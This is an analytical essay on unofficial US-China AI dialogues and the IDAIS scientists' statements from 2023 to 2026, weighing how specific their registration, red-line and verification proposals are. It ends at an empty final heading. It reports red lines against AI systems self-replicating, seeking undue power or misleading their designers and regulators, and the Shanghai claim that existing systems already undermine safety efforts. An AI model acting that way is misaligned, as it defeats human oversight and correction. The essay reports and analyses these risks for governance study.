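# Unofficial scientist dialogues as a source of AI verification and red-line proposals

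## What unofficial AI dialogues are and who holds them

Unofficial AI dialogues are meetings at which scientists, former officials and policy experts from different countries discuss the risks of artificial intelligence without speaking for their governments. The best established ones bring together Americans and Chinese, whose countries are home to most of the leading AI companies. The oldest of these has run since 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. Such meetings continued for more than two years after May 2024 while the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk. Participants mostly talk off the record, but some groups publish the points they agree on. A few of these groups make specific proposals, for instance that developers register their largest projects with a government, or that certain behaviours be off limits for any AI system.

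### Tracks and terms

Diplomats classify talks between rival states by the official status of the participants. In Track I talks, serving officials speak for their states, and what they say can bind or embarrass their governments. Track II talks are unofficial. Ryan Hass, a former US official now at the Brookings Institution think tank, describes them in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) as dialogue between former officials and experts who have no government affiliation. These participants speak only for themselves, and either government can disown whatever they come up with. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials attend in a private capacity alongside people from outside government.

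Participants sometimes treat the numbered tracks as a sequence leading to official talks, though governments are not obliged to move from one track to the next. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), the American and Chinese delegates recommended continuing Track II talks as a basis for progress to Track 1.5 and then to Track I.

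"Unofficial" also means something slightly different on each side. Chinese AI governance institutions are closer to the state than Western ones, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the international-relations researcher Yaqi Li. For example, a research network that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 includes two agencies with direct government ties. A Chinese participant may therefore have a better route to policymakers at home than an American one, but the American will have more trouble telling whether a Chinese colleague is expressing a personal view or delivering a message for the state.

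Four technical terms come up in nearly every proposal. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the process that produces it, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model performs well on its data. For the biggest models, this usually occupies a large data centre for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips. Compute attracts interest largely because chips and data centres are physical things that an outsider may be able to count, unlike ideas.

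A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should be allowed to show. A common example is a system copying itself autonomously. Verification means establishing whether a party is keeping a commitment, using evidence the other side can trust. If Beijing told Washington that no Chinese developer had carried out a training run above some agreed size, Washington would need a way to check the claim, preferably one that didn't reveal the developer's trade secrets or military work in the same building, since neither country would agree to that.

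### The main dialogues

The longest-running dialogue is between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and covers AI in national security. According to China Focus, it has held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund it without money from either government. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part on the American side, says mutual interest, not mutual trust, holds the group together. Hass, who has taken part for seven years, calls its progress jagged because some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then one achieves a good deal.

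Its most tangible product is a glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, which sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Differences in vocabulary matter because two delegations could sign the same sentence about AI safety but mean different things by it. Delegates to the digital-economy dialogue ran into this problem as well. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, so it does not correspond exactly to the American term "AI security", which centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control (AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop).

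The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together a different group, mainly senior AI scientists, with some governance experts. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, started the series in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The US-based Safe AI Forum convenes the meetings. The fifth and latest took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) records. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. Participants draft and sign a joint statement, which in London concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

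Li attributes the authority of IDAIS to its participants because they also advise their own governments. That is a good reason to pay attention to them, but it also means they are not complete outsiders. It will also make it harder to tell whether an idea reached a government through the meeting or through its members' other work.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, approaches AI as a commercial issue. It and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened the eighth round of the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The agenda covered AI, semiconductors and wireless networks. Industry took part, and the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association.

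The delegates talked off the record and then published a consensus agreement. On AI, they recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure, and that the governments open talks on model-testing methods that would work in both countries. They also wanted leading labs and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from changes in the countries' wider relationship. Finally, they asked both governments to promote AI red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere. Each recommendation is only a sentence or two long, and none includes a procedure for checking compliance.

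| Dialogue | Conveners | Start | Participants | Funding | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, on AI and national security | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | October 2019 | Former officials and policy experts | Berggruen Institute, Minderoo Foundation | Glossary of AI terms (August 2024, updated January 2026) |
| IDAIS | Safe AI Forum, with local co-hosts | October 2023 | Senior AI scientists, governance experts | Private philanthropy | Joint statements from meetings at Ditchley Park near Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026) |
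| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations; China-U.S. Green Fund | Unclear; eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials; experts from academia, think tanks and industry | Unclear | Consensus agreement with recommendations |

The funding entry for IDAIS is based on Li's general description of private foundations paying for this kind of work in the United States, not on a published budget. The table also leaves out smaller meetings. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' domestic rules for advanced AI.

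### The official channel

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Scott Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and convenes Track II dialogues himself, describes the meeting in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the American side brought technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames the preparation, since the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what to discuss.

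Both judgments are American, and not everyone shares them. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with an agreement later in 2024 on the importance of keeping human control over nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell from outside how much the meeting contributed. The governments did not hold a second round, and in January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for them to revive the talks.

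China's foreign ministry announced that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not specify the scope of the talks, and it was unclear who would attend. Bessent expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm this timetable.

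The talks took about four months to happen. In late July they were still a plan, according to Asia Times (2026), citing Reuters. On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during a recent round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" here means first within the trade-consultation mechanism, since the Geneva talks came earlier.

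A trade negotiation puts AI safety next to chip exports, which matters given what went wrong in Geneva. The Chinese delegation wanted to raise chip exports in 2024, and Singer thinks Washington should refuse to trade them against safety commitments. The session also seems to have had little substance. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites a person connected with the Chinese negotiating team who said that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific problems in November.

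Xi was in Washington that same week, and the two governments ended the visit by announcing a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also gave November as the date.

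It is unclear whether that round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also convenes the digital-economy dialogue, that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But that was a leaders' meeting, not a session of the dialogue, and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) does not suggest that they agreed on much else. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026),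 an opinion piece on what the talks should cover next, still described the next session as set for that month.

Official talks on AI therefore exist again, though barely. Edelman's case for unofficial talks begins with officials' lack of time. He says people in government cannot sit through a hundred hours of dialogue or write a fifty-page study of every issue, so they rely on outsiders to do it. He hopes a Track II group contributes better ideas than the government would otherwise have had, though he does not claim that it has better access than the government. Do these meetings produce ideas that serving officials could not have raised themselves? If so, are the ideas precise and mature enough for a government to adopt?

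## How an unofficial meeting can test an idea for a government

Besides lacking time, officials may not raise an idea with a rival government because they are afraid to voice it. A formal offer reveals what they would concede, and a refusal would embarrass them. They can instead use a trial balloon, in which someone with no authority to speak for the government proposes the idea. Officials learn how the other side reacts, then adopt the idea or disown it.

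The US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in the early 1980s. His 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* quotes his earlier definitions of it. In 1981 he stressed goodwill and reasonableness. By 1987 he was describing something closer to a way to test ideas, a process that helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without the bargaining of formal negotiations. He added that it could not replace talks between governments.

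### The steps of a trial balloon

Suppose American officials were willing to let Chinese inspectors into some US data centres in exchange for the same access in China. They couldn't easily propose this, because if Beijing refused, they would have revealed what they would concede, gained nothing, and would face angry questions in Congress.

Officials can ask a former colleague or someone else they trust to float an idea at a Track II meeting and report back, even when no official attends. Allen, Badr and colleagues (2013) describe this arrangement in *Bridging Divides*. They belonged to a Princeton policy workshop on the Middle East that interviewed 80 organizers and participants of such dialogues.

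The meeting's rule against attribution protects the former colleague, because participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The American raises mutual inspection as a personal idea, and a Chinese participant who mentions it in Beijing cannot present it as an American offer.

The Chinese participants react as individuals too. They may like the idea, dislike it or explain what would have to change. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue with Brookings, told China Daily that its work on definitions was partly about understanding why the two sides define things differently. Reasons can be more useful than a yes or no because they can show the Americans how to change a proposal, for example if the Chinese participants object only to inspectors seeing one company's chip designs.

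Next the American has to report home, and this step is unreliable. According to the US Institute of Peace (USIP), unofficial dialogues work best with some connection to the formal policy process, but the connection is often loose. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that US officials rarely debriefed the Americans who met North Koreans in Track II talks, although what was said in the talks circulated among the few experts on North Korea. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for the research organization RAND, describes informal, ad hoc contacts as the only way for ideas to reach officials in South Asia.

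Finally, the government adopts the idea or denies any connection with it. Edelman told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" over what these meetings produce. George Shultz, US secretary of state for most of the 1980s, used that deniability. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he recalls having his department tell a foreign government, more than once, that Washington had nothing to do with some initiative. He worried that unofficial talks would confuse other countries about the American position. After leaving office, he joined a few and came to value them as a way to explore options without committing anyone. His earlier worry was still reasonable, because a participant floating a personal idea looks the same as one carrying an official message.

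A test can also succeed without leading to formal negotiations. Allen and colleagues record that at talks in Stockholm in 1995, Israelis and Palestinians worked closely with senior officials on both sides and reached an understanding of what a final peace agreement would contain, but no formal negotiations followed.

### A worked example

How much a government learns from a trial balloon depends on who is reacting to it. The following illustration uses invented numbers. A government gains 10 points if it officially proposes an idea and the other side accepts, and loses 20 if the other side publicly rejects it. Saying nothing is worth 0. If the probability of acceptance is *p*, an official proposal is worth on average

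$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$$

This is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. The government first estimates *p* at 40%. At that estimate, a proposal is worth −8, so the government does not make one.

Now it tries the idea at an unofficial meeting. Suppose the counterparts respond warmly 80% of the time when their government would accept the idea, and 20% of the time when it would not. Out of 100 such cases, the other government would accept in 40, and the counterparts would respond warmly in 32 of these. It would refuse in the remaining 60, and they would respond warmly in 12 of those anyway. The probability of acceptance after a warm response is therefore

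$$\frac{32}{32+12} \approx 73\%$$

An official proposal is now worth about +1.8 points, so the government should make it. A cool response would have lowered the estimate to about 14%.

Suppose instead that the counterparts respond warmly 60% of the time even when their government would refuse. That adds 36 misleading warm responses to the 32 accurate ones, and the estimate rises only to 32/68, or 47%. A proposal would still lose almost 6 points on average, so the government should not make one, even after a warm response.

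Both sets of counterparts respond equally warmly to an idea their government would accept. The friendlier set is less useful because it also responds warmly to most ideas the government would refuse. With these stakes and this starting estimate, a warm response justifies a proposal only if counterparts are at least three times as likely to respond warmly when their government would accept the idea as when it would refuse.

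The example leaves out the harm a leak could do. Before the meeting, even the more informative test is worth only 0.8 points on average, because there is a 44% chance of a warm response, which would bring a gain of about 1.8 points. If a leak hurt as much as a public rejection, a leak risk of just 4% would cancel the benefit. Deniability is so important to officials because a government that can convincingly disown a leaked idea loses much less.

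### Connected and independent participants

Real dialogues may well attract counterparts who are friendlier to cooperation. Kaye observes that Track II typically involves moderate and pragmatic people, who would probably welcome a cooperative proposal whatever their government thought of it. She also describes participants who oppose cooperation with an adversary on principle. Neither group's reaction would show what their government thinks of the proposal.

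Organizers can address this by inviting people who know what their government would accept, such as recently retired senior officials. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Peter Jones, a former official who runs Track II dialogues, writes that influential insiders can get an idea heard at home but may not produce many new ones. Independent participants think more freely, but officials don't know or trust them. Practitioners call this the autonomy dilemma, and Jones offers no solution beyond being aware of it. A government should prefer insiders when testing an idea it already has, but include some outsiders when it is short of ideas.

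In AI, knowing what a government wants is also different from knowing what is technically possible. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found that most of the US-China dialogues drew on people with foreign-policy or military backgrounds and included too few technical and industry experts. A retired diplomat might judge well whether Beijing would tolerate inspectors in a data centre but not know whether they could learn anything there, while a computer scientist is likely to have the reverse problem.

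Chinese participants' reactions should be more informative because they are close to the state, unless a ministry has told them to respond warmly for tactical reasons. Well-informed participants on either side could also give away more. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants may reveal what their country's AI systems can do, either deliberately, to build trust, or because some subjects are hard to discuss otherwise.

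### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to the White House account in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024). In 2026, before the new official dialogue began, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. Brookings presents the agreement as a success for its unofficial (Track II) dialogue with Tsinghua.

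The dialogue had certainly covered the subject. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, led its first three rounds. The South China Morning Post reported that these rounds dealt with military AI, including which targets and data should be off limits to AI weapons. In April 2024 Hass and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that both teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Hass had also recommended the principle to officials. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, which he wrote with Graham Webster before the Geneva talks, suggests human-only launch decisions as an early win.

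The claims linking the dialogue to the two presidents' decision come from Brookings itself and vary in strength. At a January event whose transcript Brookings (2025) published, a speaker named human control of nuclear launch decisions as an area of agreement in the dialogue and was "proud to say" that the two presidents had endorsed it. The speaker claimed only that the endorsement followed the agreement. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further and credits five years of Track II discussions with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

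But Washington already held this position. Camp and Bachman trace it to 2022, when the United States, Britain and France committed to human control in a joint document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By November 2023 there were signs that China was receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). In May 2024 a US official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, and American officials hoped the Geneva talks would produce it.

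Accounts of the official channel differ. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reported that the Geneva talks were not thought to have addressed nuclear decisions. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* refers to the two governments working on nuclear command and control as a separate issue in 2024. Both could be right if officials worked on it outside Geneva.

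The American side therefore had little need to test the idea unofficially, since it had already voiced it and risked a public refusal. If the dialogue made a difference, it was more likely to the Chinese government. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and the United States had been pressing it for months to start them, according to the news report *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon use*. Chinese participants could have examined the principle in Track II without opening arms talks, and then told officials at home that China would give up little by accepting it. This is a guess, and no official on either side appears to have confirmed it publicly.

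### Four tests for claims of influence

The secrecy that lets a government test an idea also hides the evidence that it did so. Advocates don't always help. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a guide for funders, complains that arguments for these dialogues often talk about building trust without explaining how that changes what states do. Four tests make a particular claim easier to judge:

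1. Order in time: the unofficial group had the idea before the government was working on it.
2. Match of wording: the official text shares something specific with the proposal, such as an unusual number, definition or procedure.
3. Documented contact: a record or a named official shows that the proposal reached people who worked on the official text.
4. Absence of a likelier source: no earlier policy, official negotiation or public campaign explains the text equally well.

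There is only modest evidence that the Brookings dialogue influenced the Lima statement. The dialogue agreed on the principle before the presidents did, but the American commitment of 2022 predates the published accounts of that agreement, so participants may have brought the idea from Washington. The statement's wording is close to the dialogue's, but "human control" is general enough to fit the 2022 commitment just as well. Hass and Kahl wrote in Brookings' article that both teams worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly, but this doesn't show that anyone passed the principle to the people preparing for Lima. Existing US policy remains the likelier source of the text. The dialogue may still have made it easier for China to agree, but showing this would take evidence from the Chinese government.

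The interim nuclear agreement with Iran in November 2013 is a stronger case. Allen and colleagues compared its terms with proposals that Track II participants had published between 2008 and August 2013. The proposals included a verifiable trial period and a limit on uranium enrichment of 3.5 to 5 percent (a higher percentage brings uranium closer to weapons grade). The agreement limited enrichment to 5 percent and ran for a renewable six months. There was also documented contact, because some people took part in both the Track II meetings and the official talks. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, had attended Track II meetings, as had Puneet Talwar, a White House official who later played a central role in the official and secret talks.

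Even here, the matching wording is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because ordinary power-station fuel falls in the same 3.5 to 5 percent range and negotiators could easily have chosen that limit on their own. Jones thinks the unofficial meetings probably did not cause the deal, but he is sure they helped prepare the officials for each other. Similarly, Kaye found more broadly that Track II rarely changes policy dramatically and mostly works by slowly changing how influential people think. She did find some specific measures that began there, including an agreement between India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests.

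The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue may yet provide a clearer test. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts it. Another CISS article suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems with a strong deterrent effect. Which systems would count is undecided, and the article proposes starting that discussion in Track II. If the two governments later adopt a definition that first appeared in the dialogue, there will be much stronger evidence that the dialogue influenced them than there is for the Lima statement.

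## What the scientists' statements propose, 2023 to 2026

IDAIS participants have signed a statement at each of their five meetings, creating a public record to compare with later government texts. Many of the statements' demands are drastic, but most lack the details an official would need to carry them out.

### Oxford and Beijing: registration and red lines

The first statement came out on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The participants hoped to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

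The scientists wanted governments to require registration for creating, selling or using any AI model above a set capability threshold, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and have independent auditors examine developers' security and the safety of their models.

The signatories recommended red lines too, though they didn't list any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

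Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, because its developer has published the underlying numbers for anyone to download, and people may be running it on thousands of private machines. The London signatories conceded in 2026 that such releases are irreversible. The harshest penalty in the Oxford statement would therefore fail against some of the copies that registration was meant to cover.

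The statement's only number is a spending target. Leading developers would put at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets into safety, and governments would fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. But the signatories did not define safety research, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling its work on product reliability.

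The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, filled in the missing red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants wrote that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
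- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

This is an improvement, because people can at least argue about whether a particular system has crossed one of these lines. But they would argue for a long time about what counts as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The self-improvement line also has a large exception, since a laboratory could use its model to build a more capable successor as long as its staff approved and helped.

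Three of the red lines prohibit capabilities, which a regulator could in principle test for before release, but the one on power seeking prohibits actions, so evidence of a violation might come only after the harm.

In the same statement, the signatories extended registration to training runs and allowed the threshold to be based on compute as well as capability. The compute option made registration more practical because a developer can estimate compute before training but cannot be sure of a model's capabilities until it is trained. The signatories wanted countries to introduce registration "immediately", but did not specify a compute threshold.

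The signatories proposed to enforce global AI standards through trade. An international audit would determine whether a country's AI regulations met the standards, and its access to global markets would depend on the result. Losing that access would be a severe penalty. The plan would also require the United States and China to accept an auditor who could rule against them, and the signatories did not say who that would be.

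### Venice: safety cases and research on verification

The Venice meeting of September 2024 produced a longer and more carefully structured text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called it the group's most substantive consensus so far. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the meeting, but the praise seems fair.

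The signatories proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. Countries would use it to agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (measurable signs that trigger a response agreed in advance). The signatories gave loss of market access as an example of a penalty for non-compliance. In Beijing it had been the central means of enforcement.

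They also explained how a regulator might act before a system crossed a red line. Each line would have an early-warning threshold, a level of capability suggesting that a model was approaching the line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

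The signatories thought testing alone was too coarse a way to assess an advanced model, so they wanted the safety case to be a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. They did not set a threshold for acceptable risk, so a developer that calculated a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could still not know whether it had passed.

Their third proposal was to fund research into verification. At first, new methods would let governments check a developer's test results and whether promised safeguards were in place. Later, governments might use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of "significant" training runs. The signatories mentioned independent audits, software records and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or attached to AI chips that report or limit how the chips are used. They mentioned chips only briefly, as something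 that might "eventually" contribute. The proposed research might produce a way to check chips, but it would not yet be a system governments could adopt.

Funds for this research would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI R&D, rather than a third. The target is vaguer, but the proposal partly solves the relabelling problem, because a range of governments and philanthropists would pay for the work and developers would not simply be classifying their own spending.

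### Shanghai and London: from deception to outside attackers

Participants at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai discussed AI systems that deceive people. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings, lists three demands. Developers would have to evaluate advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Countries would agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers would work on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe afterwards.

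The word "verifiable" is new and important, but the organisers' account gives no method of verification. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched two months later, also called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines".

Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Its newsletter, *Special Edition*, found that much of the statement echoed earlier ones. The main difference was urgency. Earlier signatories had mostly described future risks, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

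By the London meeting in April 2026, the subject had become attacks by people using AI. The full text on Tsinghua AIR's website includes a forecast that, within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. The signatories wanted governments and developers to jointly set capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model that reached one would need testing before release, and its developer might have to delay the release while others fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit.

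They wanted a "legal compact" to establish these thresholds because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. A compact could be a treaty, a set of national laws or contracts between governments and companies. The official Chinese translation uses a word closer to "contract", but this does not make clear which they meant.

For biology, the signatories recommended mandatory international screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material. They also proposed tiers of oversight modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use, with authorities getting early access to the most worrying models. Their advice to developers included removing dangerous biological knowledge from the data used to train open-weight models.

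The Beijing signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some of the most advanced systems could execute offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. They did not say whether any system had crossed the Beijing line, and it would have been hard to tell because nobody had decided how large a "serious" loss was. They also did not call for a shutdown, which the Oxford signatories would have done. They recommended managing the capability, which the group had once wanted to prohibit, through testing, delay, identity checks on users and early access for trusted defenders.

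### How specific the proposals are

The following table shows how the main ideas changed between meetings. The Shanghai column follows the organisers' summary and may understate the full statement.

| Idea | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Models above a capability threshold | Adds training runs and compute thresholds | Models; states may also declare "significant" training runs | Not in summary | Absent |
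| Red lines | Requested but not listed | Five listed | Adds early-warning thresholds | Adds "verifiable" and a coordinating body | Absent; cyber thresholds instead |
| Evidence of safety | To regulators' satisfaction | Evaluations, quantitative guarantees or proofs | Quantitative safety case | Evaluations, red-teaming, monitoring | Testing above a cyber threshold |
| Safety spending | At least one third of R&D | At least one third of R&D | "Significant fraction" of global R&D | Safe-by-design research, no figure | Public funding, no figure |
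| Market access | Absent | Depends on an international audit | One possible penalty | Not in summary | Absent |
| Data centres and chips | Monitoring of large data centres | Absent | Chip mechanisms, "eventually" | Not in summary | Absent |

The proposals on red lines and evidence of safety became clearer up to the Venice statement. The registration proposal was most precise in the Beijing statement and became less prominent afterwards. Later statements kept the spending target but dropped the specific figure. The market penalty was reduced to an example and then dropped.

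An official would need specific details to adopt one of these proposals. In the next table, "yes" means an official could use the answer as written. "Partly" means the signatories named only a general type, such as governments or an audit, or asked for quick action without setting a date.

| Meeting | Proposal | Number? | Named body? | Method of checking? | Consequence for breach? | Date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
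| Oxford | Registration of models | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Oxford | Monitoring of data centres | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Oxford | Independent audits of developers | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Oxford | Shutdown after crossing a red line | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Oxford, Beijing | One third of R&D on safety | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Beijing | Five red lines | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
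| Beijing | Registration of models and training runs | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Beijing | Market access tied to an audit | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Venice | Emergency agreements | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Venice | Safety cases | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Venice | Safety and verification funds | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Venice | Checks between states, including on chips | No | No | Partly | No | No |
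| Shanghai | Safety assurance from developers | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Shanghai | Verifiable global red lines | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Shanghai | Safe-by-design research | No | No | No | No | No |
| London | Cyber thresholds in a legal compact | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| London | Identity checks for users of advanced cyber models | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| London | Tiered oversight of biological capabilities | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
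| London | Sharing of cyber threat information | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| London | Mandatory screening of DNA orders | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Only three of the 100 entries are "yes", and none of the three is for a named body, a method of checking or a date. Some scores are debatable. For example, the London signatories mentioned Interpol, but only to say that its cooperation with developers "would be welcome".

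A proposal would score "yes" five times if it read something like this invented example: from 1 January 2028, developers must notify a named ministry 30 days before any training run above a stated number of operations, inspectors will compare the notice with the data centre's electricity records, and the ministry will ban the sale of any unregistered model. Such a proposal is useful to a negotiator because every part of it is specific enough to object to.

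### Why registration and chips are missing from the London text

The organisers do not appear to have explained publicly why the London statement leaves out registration, chips and checks between states. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an account from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute Yao heads, explains only the topics the statement covers, saying that cyberattacks are an imminent threat and biological misuse is not far behind.

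The change of subject probably explains some of the omissions. If a developer might lose control of its own system, a rival government has good reason to want to inspect that developer's data centres. It has less reason to do so when the threat is criminals using AI, because they threaten both countries and each has its own reasons to stop them. The London signatories were also worried about the coming year, which was too soon for chip mechanisms that the Venice signatories expected only "eventually". IDAIS changes topic between meetings, so the participants may not have abandoned these ideas.

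Politics may also have influenced the scientists' choice of subject. A month after the London meeting, Bessent said the planned official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The scientists' subject was close to what the two governments were willing to discuss, though this may not have been deliberate.

But the countries would still need to check each other. A criminal anywhere can download an open-weight model, so an American hospital's security depends partly on how well a Chinese developer tested its model before release, and vice versa. The London signatories wanted each leading AI country to be able to evaluate models itself. That would let the US government test a Chinese open-weight model, but only after its release, when nobody could recall it. To act earlier, the US government would have to trust Chinese tests or have some way to verify them.

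Leaving out registration is even harder to explain. A government cannot insist on testing a model before release if it doesn't know the model exists, and registration is the obvious way to find out. The cyber thresholds therefore seem to need registration, which the same group proposed in 2023 and had dropped by 2026.

### Compromise or unfinished work

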